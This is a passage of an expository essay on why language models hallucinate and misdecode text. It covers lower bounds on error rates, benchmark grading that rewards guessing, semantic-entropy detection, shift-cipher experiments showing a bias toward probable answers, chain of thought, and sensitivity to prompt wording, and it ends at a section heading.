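Patterns learned from other contexts do not help a model predict a fact that follows no pattern. A model could learn a million birthdays and still have no basis for predicting the next person's. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open-source model, the same question three times in the DeepSeek app on 11 May 2025: "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? If you know, just respond with DD-MM." It answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

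Next-token prediction explains this case well. A question about someone's birthday leaves little doubt that a date comes next, but the model has almost no basis for choosing which date if the training text never gave the birthday or the model retained nothing of it. It then minimizes expected loss by spreading probability evenly over all 365 dates (ignoring leap years). Two answers sampled from that even spread match once in 365 times on average, and three all differ about 99% of the time.

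The account also suggests why the model did not decline to answer. People who start to write down a birthday usually know it. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model is unlikely to break off and admit ignorance if its training text contains no such retractions. But the app serves an assistant, so post-training could have taught the model to decline. Also, three answers to one question are only an illustration.

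### From missing birthdays to a minimum error rate

Kalai and Vempala derived a lower bound on how often a base model produces plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations. The bound covers arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from rules or other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, where and why. It doesn't cover inequalities such as 17 < 252,395, because a model can learn the rule behind them.

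The first step is to estimate how much the training text leaves out. Suppose the text contains 10,000 statements of birthdays, drawn independently from the same source, and 2,000 of them are about people whose birthday the text states only once. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 9,999 don't include that person's birthday. So the chance that the next statement from the source is about someone new is also about 20%. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

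A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to whole statements. A model is calibrated in their sense if the statements to which it gives a particular probability each make up, on average, that share of what the source produces. A model that produced only statements from its training text would give them 100% of its probability, but they account for only about 80% of what the source produces. A calibrated model therefore has to put about 20% of its probability on statements that aren't in that text.

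Nearly all of those statements are false, because each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays and only one right one, and nothing in the text shows which is right. The error rate is therefore at least about 20%, minus a correction for any miscalibration and some smaller terms.

The number of birthdays stated once, 2,000 here, measures how much the text omits. It doesn't imply that the model will get those birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala construct a calibrated model that memorises every stated fact and guesses about the rest, and its rate of false statements is no higher than the share of facts stated once. A real transformer may do worse. Nguyen's small models reproduced some continuations that appeared once in their training text but gave others almost no probability.

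Training on prediction tends to produce calibration, and Kalai and colleagues explain why with an argument much like Cao and Vempala's. If a model gave its more confident statements too much total probability, scaling that probability down would reduce the loss, so a network flexible enough to do that should not finish training badly miscalibrated. A perfect predictor of an error-free source would make no errors. A trained model still makes them because it has been fitted to only part of the source.

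### The bound with numbers

The 2025 paper extends the argument to prompts and to the answer "I don't know" by considering how well a model can sort true statements from false ones. In the test, half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods, and a model counts as accepting a birthday if it gives that date a probability above 1/364. For a person missing from the training text, a calibrated model gives every date a probability of 1/365, so it rejects them all, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when generating is at least about twice its error rate on this test. Here that minimum is nearly 100%, which matches the error rate of blind guessing.

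For birthdays, with probability at least 99%, the result is

error rate ≥ S/N − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples, S the number of people whose birthday appears exactly once, and δ the miscalibration.

| | N = 10,000 | N = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Once-stated share, S/N | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Correction for the number of wrong dates | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Correction for sample size | 0.90 | 0.015 |
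| Guaranteed error rate if δ = 0 | none | 0.18 |

With 10,000 statements, the theorem guarantees nothing because the sample-size correction is larger than the share. At a share of 20%, the bound rises above zero only after roughly a third of a million statements. This reflects cautious constants in the proof more than doubt about the estimate. With 100 million statements, the bound is 18%. It could not be much higher, because Kalai and colleagues show that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most about 20.1%. The 2023 bound has a smaller sample-size correction but also subtracts 300 times the ratio of true to false statements. For birthdays that is 300/364, or 0.82, which exceeds the 20% share, so the bound guarantees nothing. It suits facts with far more false alternatives, such as the lunches.

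The share is a share of statements, not of people. If the other 8,000 statements in the small example concerned 400 celebrities, with 20 mentions each, then 83% of the people in the text would have a once-stated birthday, but the relevant share would still be 20%. The error rate is also an average, with each question weighted by how often it comes up in the training text. Errors should therefore be far more common than average for someone who asks mainly about obscure people, and rare for someone who asks about Einstein.

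### How realistic the assumptions are

Kalai and Vempala assume that the training text is entirely true, that each document contains at most one fact, and that documents are independent draws from a world that does not change. They expect more realistic conditions to raise the error rate in most cases, but say that some could lower it, for instance if several facts in one document help the model. They also acknowledge that nobody can feasibly compute their form of calibration for many models.

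Independence seems to me the least realistic of these assumptions for web text, since sites copy one another. A birthday from a single obituary may turn up fifty times. The copies lower the share of birthdays stated only once without adding any people, so an estimate based on that share would understate what is missing. Developers remove some duplicates, which partly corrects this.

A simulation in Miao and Kearns's *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) gives the bound some support. They trained n-gram models on artificial data and varied the share of facts that appeared once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, which allowed the error rate to stay far below the share of once-stated facts, so that share alone does not predict the error rate. In some cases, giving extra weight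 to about 6% of the training examples halved the false output but made the models less calibrated, a trade-off the theory implies.

The most important assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, observe that under this assumption a model could almost never produce a true statement absent from its training text. But in science, known materials make some unknown ones more plausible than others. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then checked the output against results newer than the models' knowledge. In two families of models, a larger share of examples seen only once led to more correct new answers.

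In one version of the theory, if a model's new candidates have an average probability γ of being true, it produces γ/(1 − γ) true ones for each false one. When γ is 1/2, it produces one true candidate for each false one, but for a birthday with no evidence, γ is 1/365 and it produces one true candidate for every 364 false ones. How useful varied output is therefore depends on how much evidence the training text provides about unseen cases, and birthdays are close to the worst case.

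The argument also does not cover invented references, a well-known kind of falsehood. Kalai and Vempala note that books and articles usually appear in several indexes, so there is little statistical reason for a model to invent them. They suggest limited capacity as one explanation for why models still do.

### Why assistants still guess

A base model has to guess to stay calibrated, but an assistant does not. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered questions from a fixed database and otherwise output "I don't know". They argue that assistants keep guessing because of how developers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a random guess at a birthday earns more on average (1/365 of a point) than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit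 for abstaining.

Their remedy is to state a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. With a penalty of t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only if the probability of being right is above t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, so an answer with probability q of being right scores q − 3(1 − q) = 4q − 3 on average, which is positive only when q is above 0.75.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the work, adds a comparison on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy score was slightly lower. This is good evidence that accuracy rankings favour guessing, but weaker evidence that rankings are why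 assistants keep guessing, since OpenAI released the more cautious model anyway.

Another difficulty is that some wrong answers are not guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models can repeat common misconceptions with confidence. A penalty would do little to prevent this, because a model that gives a falsehood a probability of 95% should still answer. The same paper notes that automatic graders sometimes mark a valid answer wrong because it is missing from their list of accepted wordings, so some valid answers would be penalized.

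Telling a model when to abstain can prevent false answers. In a 50-item test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain eliminated false answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but both models also declined 10% of the answerable items. DeepSeek-V3 was told to answer "if you know" and still gave three wrong dates. So an instruction is not enough for every model, and developers may have to train some models to abstain. Neither the proof nor the survey of benchmarks can show whether different benchmarks would lead them to do so.

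### Disagreement as a warning sign

If a model's answers vary more when it lacks information, that variation can help to detect the gap. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to build a test for confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the sampling seed can change them. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, the correct protein variant, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

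Counting different strings would not work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. The method has three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over groups. A simpler variant uses the share of answers in each group.

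With the simpler variant, the entropy is 3.32 bits if ten answers each give a different date, and zero if all ten give the same date in different words. If eight answers agree and the other two each give a different date, the entropy is 0.92 bits.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and arithmetic word problems. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal values.

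A score of 0.79, measured on models that are now old, means that about one pair in five comes out in the wrong order. That is accurate enough to help choose which answers to check, but not to show that any one of them is correct. The method probably does better on confabulations alone, because the scoring also counted consistent mistakes, which the method was not designed to catch.

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried a cruder version on four newer models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. It gave the first answer if they were and abstained otherwise. Wrong answers fell for all four models, and correct answers fell as well. The drop in wrong answers means that some of the models' errors still varied from draw to draw.

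The arithmetic of two draws explains both results. The table assumes that the model always judges consistency correctly.

| Model's distribution over answers | Gives the right answer | Gives a wrong answer | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer 0.6, the rest spread thinly | 36% | about 0% | 64% |
| Even spread over 365 dates | about 0% | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| Right answer 0.1, one wrong answer 0.9 | 1% | 81% | 18% |

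In the top row, the check cuts accuracy from 60% to 36% while removing nearly every error. This looks worse under ordinary grading, but if each wrong answer subtracts a point, the average score rises from 0.20 to 0.36.

### Errors that come out the same every time

The bottom row of the table shows the main limit of any test based on agreement between samples. Suppose an encyclopedia prints the wrong birthday and a hundred websites copy it. The prediction account implies that a well-trained model should put most of its probability on the wrong date and repeat it in nearly every sample. Entropy would then be low, just as it would be for a correct date repeated as often, because entropy measures only how concentrated the distribution is. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not address errors of this kind. Post-training can also weaken the link between a model's probabilities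 and its accuracy.

The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as ready to use as a safety gate and treats answers that agree as more trustworthy. They are more trustworthy on average, but if many documents in the training text gave an outdated dose, the model would repeat that dose in every sample and the answer would pass the gate. Checking the answer against a current source could catch the mistake.

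Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of error. A request to name any composer born in March has many right answers, so a good model's answers should vary. Grouping errors can sometimes make consistent answers look like disagreement. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some of its answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

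Answers can vary even when the prompt contains everything the model needs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and each time its answer was 2 or 3, when the correct answer is 1. They attribute the error partly to tokens, since the model receives the word in pieces such as "EEP" and "SEE", not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. If V3 gave its two wrong answers equally often, a check that asked twice and accepted matching answers would accept a wrong one half the time.

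## Deciphering text when the correct answer is improbable

DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" even though the prompt contained everything it needed. Errors like this are a harder test of the prediction account than unknown birthdays are, because an ideal predictor would have no uncertainty about a task with exactly one right answer. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, the journal version of the 2023 preprint mentioned earlier, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) used how developers train models to predict which of these tasks the models would get wrong, and then ran the tests.

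The running example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet, wrapping from "z" to "a". With a shift of 13, "chanted" becomes "punagrq", because c moves to p, h to u, a to n and so on. Moving each letter back 13 places recovers the word. The procedure is the same for every message and every shift, so someone who can decode one message should be able to decode the others about as well.

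### Three predictions from the training task

Because most of a model's training is next-token prediction, McCoy and colleagues expected that accuracy would depend on three things, even in tasks where probability is logically irrelevant:

- how probable the correct output is as a piece of text
- how often the task appears in internet text, compared with equally simple tasks that are rarer
- how probable the input is, though they expected this to matter less often

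They expected the probability of the input to have a weaker effect because a network that has learned a task can usually apply it to new inputs. They expected an exception for tasks that depend on experience with the particular input, such as recalling a person's birthday. On that task, the probability of the input did have a large effect on all the models.

The tests covered eleven tasks and five models: Llama 3, Gemini 1.0, the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the February 2024 version of Claude 3. All five ran at temperature zero, with a plain instruction and no request to reason step by step.

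For the cipher test, McCoy and colleagues took probable sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with unlikely ones to make sentences like "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", then shuffled those sentences to make ones like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Each set had 100 sentences. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

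| GPT-4's task | Favourable condition | Unfavourable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | Probable answer: 51% | Improbable answer: 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probable answer: 97% | Improbable answer: 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Probable answer: 83% | Improbable answer: 2% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Most common variant: 42% | Rare variant: 23% |
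| Encode with a shift of 13 | Probable input: 21% | Improbable input: 11% |

The Pig Latin result is striking because the variants differ only in the syllable added to words that begin with a vowel. For example, "and" becomes "andway" in one and "andhay" in another.

Task frequency made a bigger difference for ciphers. The most common shifts in a large web corpus were 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 13, which people use in online forums to hide spoilers, appears over 100 times as often as a shift of 12. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages at each of the three common shifts and fewer than 3% at any other shift. Claude 3 did well at some rare shifts, which suggests a more general method, but its accuracy also peaked at 13.

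The wrong answers were often ordinary sentences. In one test, McCoy and colleagues replaced one word of a probable sentence with an improbable but grammatical one. The correct answer for one item was that some names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote that they "were changed for security reasons". Both GPT models produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. That pattern is better evidence than any single error, and this error has another possible explanation. The fifth letter of "punagrq", the encoded form of "chanted", is g, so GPT-4 would also have written "changed" if it had left that letter undecoded.

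### Bayes' rule with an imperfect decoder

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule:

p(answer | ciphertext) ∝ p(ciphertext | answer) × p(answer)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right, the likelihood, measures how well a candidate answer accounts for the ciphertext. The second, the prior, measures how probable the candidate is as ordinary text. Only "chanted" becomes "punagrq" under a shift of 13, so a perfect decoder would give every other word a likelihood of zero, and the prior would make no difference. But a trained network rarely produces exact zeros, and when a wrong answer has a likelihood above zero, its prior matters too.

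Suppose that the ciphertext, as the network processes it, favours "chanted" over "changed" by 9 to 1, while ordinary text favours "changed" by 20 to 1. The combined odds for "chanted" are then 9 to 20. If there are no other candidates, its probability is 9/29, or about 31%. Sampling at temperature 1 would give "chanted", the correct word, about three times in ten, and greedy decoding would always give "changed".

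The same calculation covers other cases:

| Ciphertext favours the correct word by | Ordinary text favours the rival 20 to 1 | No preference | Ordinary text favours the correct word 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 9 to 1 | 31% | 90% | 99.4% |
| 99 to 1 | 83% | 99% | 99.95% |
| 999 to 1 | 98% | 99.9% | 99.995% |
| Decisive evidence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The answer becomes more probable as text from left to right in each row, and the network becomes better at decoding from top to bottom in each column, as it should with more training on a common cipher.

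An ideal predictor that knew the cipher would always be in the bottom row, so the errors come from approximation as well as prediction. The network doesn't use all the evidence in the ciphertext, and its training on ordinary text influences which wrong answer it gives.

The top row describes a model that cannot decode and relies only on its prior. GPT-4 came close to this when McCoy and colleagues gave it a sentence about a professor who had founded a newspaper, encoded with a shift of 10. It answered with "To be or not to be" and the lines that follow.

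In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random strings give no evidence for any particular shift, but all three models strongly preferred some shifts to others, and their preferences differed. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model concentrated on a single shift, which might reflect the shift of 3 that Julius Caesar used.

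Cheng and colleagues treat the prior as a summary of a model's behaviour and do not assume that the network carries out Bayesian inference. The same caution applies to the cipher errors, because Bayes' rule is an identity and one can split any set of output probabilities into a likelihood and a prior after the fact. The testable claim is that an independent estimate of p(answer) predicts which answers models get wrong. McCoy and colleagues tested this with estimates from GPT-2, an older model. In five tasks, output probability had a significant effect in all but two combinations of model and task, and in one of those two the model scored zero throughout.

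This is fairly good evidence for the training-objective claim, because the predictions follow from an analysis of the training task. It is weaker evidence that next-token prediction in particular is responsible. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and that any system that learns statistically would probably do better on common tasks.

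### Written steps and the final answer

The 2023 tests required an immediate answer. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 decode individual seven-letter strings while writing out one letter per step. Generating intermediate steps like this is called chain of thought. The strings ranged from words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". Each was exactly two tokens long, so the nonsense was not harder merely because it was split into more tokens.

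Without written steps, GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts. With them, it averaged 32%. At a shift of 13, it decoded 70% of the most probable words and 26% of the least probable. Prabhakar and colleagues also checked whether the letters in the steps spelled the right word, and these counts locate the problem:

| Steps and final answer, shift of 13 | 100 probable words | 100 improbable words |
|---|---|---|
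| Steps right, answer right | 15 | 7 |
| Steps right, answer wrong | 1 | 9 |
| Steps wrong, answer right | 55 | 19 |
| Steps wrong, answer wrong | 29 | 65 |

The steps were right for 16 of the 100 words in each group, so the whole difference between 70% and 26% accuracy arose when GPT-4 went from the steps to the final answer. It corrected 55 of the 84 misspelled probable words but only 19 of the 84 misspelled improbable ones, and it introduced errors into 9 of the 16 improbable words that the steps had spelled correctly. For example, if the steps spell "staz" and the model answers "stay", it will be right if the z was a mistake and wrong if the message really said "staz".

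The repairs probably have another source besides the prior. At a shift of 4, which is rarer than a shift of 13, GPT-4 repaired 34 of 74 faulty spellings of probable words and 1 of 79 faulty spellings of improbable words. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had seen enough text with a shift of 13 to get the answer directly from the ciphertext as well as through the steps.

GPT-4 was also doing something like calculation. Its accuracy fell as the shift rose towards 12 and recovered towards 25, apart from a spike at 13, as one would expect if it counted in whichever direction was shorter and sometimes made mistakes. For shifts of 20 to 23, many wrong letters were exactly those produced by counting the right number of places in the wrong direction. Corpus frequencies alone would not explain these errors.

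Writing out the steps helped GPT-4 because it put the letters in the context, where later predictions could depend on them. When Prabhakar and colleagues told the model to work out each letter but write an asterisk in its place, accuracy dropped to about the level without steps.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) found a similar gap in GPT-4o at the end of 2024. When asked only to decode the text, the model wrote out the letter mappings anyway. At a shift of 3, it decoded all 25 texts made of real words but only 7 of 25 made of nonsense words. At a shift of 9, it decoded 17 of the real-word texts and 8 of the nonsense ones. Musawi and Lu suspect that GPT-4o had memorised the encoded forms of common words. This could explain part of the gap at 3, the traditional Caesar shift, but is less convincing at 9, where there is much less encoded text to memorise. A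 preference for probable answers would produce a gap at both shifts.

### Averaging over reasoning texts

A model that reasons before answering first generates a reasoning text, r, and then an answer that depends on it. Someone who looks only at the answers sees an average over all the reasoning texts that the model might have written:

p(answer) = Σᵣ p(r) × p(answer | r)

Both probabilities on the right also depend on the prompt. Suppose that 80% of the possible reasoning texts for "punagrq" spell out the right letters, and that the model then answers "chanted" 95% of the time. The other 20% contain a slip, after which it answers "chanted" only 10% of the time. The overall probability of "chanted" is

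0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78.

This is much better than the 31% in the earlier example. If "changed" is the only other answer, two samples agree 66% of the time, compared with 57% without reasoning.

Most of the remaining variation comes from the reasoning. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the variance of the score is 0.78 × 0.22, or about 0.172. The random draw of an answer once the reasoning is fixed contributes 0.056, and differences between reasoning texts contribute 0.116. Choosing the final answer greedily would not help much. It would remove all errors after good reasoning, but the model would always be wrong after a slip, so one answer in five would still be wrong.

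Reasoning can also make answers vary more. A model that answers without reasoning might say "changed" 95% of the time and the correct "chanted" 5% of the time. Two of its answers agree about 90% of the time, but nearly all of them are wrong. If reasoning raises the probability of "chanted" to 60%, agreement falls to 52%, even though far more of the answers are right. A model may also write different reasoning every time yet always reach the same answer.

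Sampling several answers and taking the most common one reduces the variation, but it improves accuracy only if the right answer is already the model's most likely one. With five samples, a model that is right 78% of the time gives a correct majority 93% of the time, while a model that is right 31% of the time does so only 18% of the time.

Separating these kinds of error takes repeated runs. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) describes giving a model each multiple-choice question with ten different sets of worked examples and drawing three answers for each set. The 30 answers per question let researchers estimate how much of the error is consistent and how much changes with the examples or the random draw.

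The formula does not specify how the model gets from r to the answer. One reasoning text may contain several attempts with different results. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) says it is unclear how DeepSeek-R1 arrives at an answer when its attempts contradict one another. Prabhakar and colleagues' counts show that even a short, correct set of steps does not always determine the answer.

### Models trained to reason

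OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning to produce a chain of thought before its answer. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their earlier tests on o1-preview, the version released in September 2024. Its accuracy on the shift cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap is 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. With about 100 sentences at each probability level, this difference could easily be chance. Training on reasoning made o1-preview a much better decoder but did not noticeably reduce the effect of answer probability.

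The frequency of the task seemed to matter less. On the original tests, o1-preview did about as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones, but its accuracy was close to 100% on many of them, which left little room for a difference. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. On ciphers, its accuracy was similar for shifts of 12 and 13 when the sentences were the most probable ones, but higher for 13 when they were less probable. The table of odds has the same pattern, since raising the evidence from 9:1 to 999:1 makes almost no difference in the right-hand column but raises accuracy from 31% to 98% in the left-hand one.

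The length of o1-preview's hidden reasoning provided a second measure. Acronyms are commonly formed from the first letters of words and rarely from the second. The model's accuracy was 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one, but it used far more tokens on the rare one. It also tended to use more tokens when the correct answer was improbable.

OpenAI disclosed only the number of tokens in the reasoning, so McCoy and colleagues could not find the source of the effect. They suggest that the model may drift towards probable text while it writes the reasoning, or that it may favour reasoning that ends in a plausible answer. Under the averaging formula, either bias would change p(answer).

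Tests from 2025 included more reasoning models. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) encrypted 262 invented texts, such as sentences containing passport details, with nine different ciphers. Each model saw three examples of a cipher and had to infer the rule before decoding a new text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 45%, followed by o1 at 41%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 26%. These scores aren't comparable with those for shift ciphers, because the shift-cipher prompts state the shift. Naming the encryption method raised R1's score by 32 points.

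The errors are more informative than the scores, because models often replaced the correct word with a synonym, which letter-by-letter decoding would not produce. Li and colleagues then added noise to the 40 texts that another language model was best at predicting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 59% to 25%, and the score of o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, fell from 24% to 6%. A model that decoded each character mechanically should not be affected that much. This test is less precise than the comparison of "chanted" and "changed", because noise may make a text harder to process for reasons other than lower predictability.

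*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports a related effect in more recent models. The models behaved differently on probability problems with familiar wording than on reworded versions with the same structure, and results also depended on the thinking setting. This is evidence that familiarity still matters for some recent models, but it does not measure sensitivity to the probability of the answer.

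An assistant may also be able to run code, and a few lines of Python can decode any shift cipher, as accurately when the answer is "chanted" as when it is "changed". McCoy and colleagues noticed informally that a version of GPT-4 able to run code did much better on their tasks. Good performance by such a system is therefore weak evidence about the probabilities its underlying model assigns.

### The objection from new mathematics

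By 2026, AI systems had solved open problems in mathematics. This appears to refute the prediction account, because a proof that nobody has written is not in the training text. It also seems odd that a system biased towards probable text could find such a proof.

The results are evidence against the corpus-count claim. A table of long passages would not contain the new proof, and counts of short token sequences don't explain how an argument stays consistent over many pages. The results also refute the popular conclusion that a predictor can only repeat what people have already written.

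A text can be new even if each step in it is probable given the steps before. If a proof has 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.999, the whole proof will be right 37% of the time. With probability 0.99 per step, it will be right only 0.004% of the time. So a small improvement in the approximation can turn a model that almost never completes a long argument into one that often does.

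We also can't tell from a solved problem how a model's typical attempt turns out. If one reasoning text in 10,000 led to a valid proof, there would be a more than 99% chance of at least one valid proof in 50,000 independent attempts, and a reliable proof checker could find it. The published proof would then come from a model whose other outputs were nearly all wrong.

The ideal-predictor claim still holds as a claim about how much ability prediction can require. Yudkowsky's factoring example implied that a good enough predictor might have to solve problems that the writers of its training text could not. But the claim describes current assistants less well. In human writing, the statement of an open problem is usually followed by partial results and failed attempts, so a perfect predictor of that writing would usually produce those. A system that reliably tries to finish the proof is doing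 something other than predicting human writing, probably because post-training rewarded correct answers.

The training-objective claim also holds, provided that it covers all of the training. McCoy and colleagues make this point about o1, attributing its strengths to training on reasoning and its remaining sensitivity to probability to training on prediction. With two explanations available, the claim risks fitting any result, but it can still be tested because it predicts that when two problems need the same steps, the one with the more probable answer should be easier. Solved open problems do not test this, because they do not come in such pairs. A fair test would use matched problems that are hard enough for the model to fail sometimes, and would compare the length of the reasoning as well as accuracy. If neither depended on how probable the answer was, that would be strong evidence against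 the claim for that model.

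## The same request in different words

Someone who wants to know the capital of Japan can ask in a sentence, or type "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" and let the model continue the list. We have reason to expect a next-token predictor to produce different distributions after these two prompts, because the wording of a prompt is evidence about what kind of document the model is continuing.

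### Wording as evidence

Questions typed without capital letters are more common on forums than in exam papers, and different sorts of answer follow them. A model that has learned from both has to infer from the prompt which kind of text it is in. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, made this precise by assuming that every training document has a hidden concept. In a short biography, for example, a nationality tends to follow the name, and an occupation tends to follow the nationality. A perfect predictor averages over the concepts that the text so far might have. With a finite list of possible tasks in place of concepts, the average is

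p(y | prompt) = Σₜ p(t | prompt) × p(y | prompt, t)

where y is an output and t is a task. The factor p(t | prompt) measures how strongly the prompt suggests a task, and p(y | prompt, t) is the probability of the output if that is the task. Rewording a request can change both.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a prompt that misled a model: "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The intended task was to name each product's producer, so the right answer was "Dodge", which made the car in the film *The Blues Brothers*. But "North Korea" could be either the producer of the Hwasong-6 missile or its country, and the model answered "America".

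Suppose that "Siri: Apple" favours the producer task over the country task by 20 to 1, and that the missile example favours the country task by 10 to 1. If the two tasks were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 2 to 1 for the producer task, a probability of 0.67. If the model answers "Dodge" 90% of the time when naming producers and never otherwise, it will answer "Dodge" 60% of the time overall. Replacing the missile example with "Gmail: Google", which also favours the producer task by 20 to 1, makes that task almost certain and raises "Dodge" to nearly 90%, without changing the model's information about cars.

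Xie and colleagues prove that, in their setting, evidence from further examples accumulates until the right concept dominates. The proof requires each example to carry enough information to outweigh the oddness of the prompt. A list of examples is odd because "Mahatma Gandhi" rarely comes straight after "German" in a biography, and the choice of separator can make it odder. The proof assumes a model that fits its training distribution exactly, so even a perfect predictor could be sensitive to formatting when a prompt has only a few examples.

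A prompt's wording also gives the model evidence about the writer. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and two smaller open models on 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice. The prompts signalled the user's race through a first name, an explicit note, an earlier conversation or, for Black users only, African American dialect. The right advice never depended on race. For each cue, they measured how the answers changed relative to the same prompts without a cue. These changes correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White users under the same cue, but at only about 0.66 between different types of cue for the same group.

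The way a prompt signalled identity therefore affected the answers more than the identity itself. One would expect this from a model that conditions on text rather than on a social category, because a note giving the user's name and a sentence in dialect belong to different kinds of document. The correlations probably overstate the similarity somewhat, because every change is measured from the same no-cue answers, and random error in those answers raises all the correlations.

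### What an ideal predictor would share

An ideal predictor would change its predictions with the wording whenever the wording carries information about what comes next, but a trained model can also change its predictions when the wording carries none. For example, if the source continued "Answer:" and "ANSWER:" with identical probabilities, but a model gave the right answer a probability of 80% after one and 50% after the other, the difference would be approximation error.

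Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, describe how such errors can arise. They treat the model as a smooth function and approximate the change in the next token's log-probability by its gradient (how steeply it changes as the input changes) multiplied by the difference between two prompts. The resulting upper limit on the change is large when the gradient is steep or the prompts are far apart as inputs. Two prompts can mean the same thing and still be far apart as inputs. Training on prediction flattens the gradient between them only to the extent that doing so improves prediction of the training text.

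Behaviour alone rarely shows which kind of sensitivity a model has, because nobody knows the source's true probabilities for real text. Even a faithful predictor might answer carelessly typed questions less accurately, since such questions may well get worse answers on the internet. A model whose answers stay the same might be ignoring differences that an ideal predictor would use. An ideal predictor of human text would also reproduce any discrimination in that text, so showing that a response to wording is good prediction does not show that it is acceptable.

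Comparing how models respond to a rewording is a partial test of whether they are close to the ideal predictor. Two models that both came close to the ideal predictor for the same source would respond in the same way, so if one gets better and the other worse, at least one is departing from the ideal. The test is only partial because developers use different training text and post-training, and even training runs on the same text disagree somewhat.

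### One creativity task, twelve models

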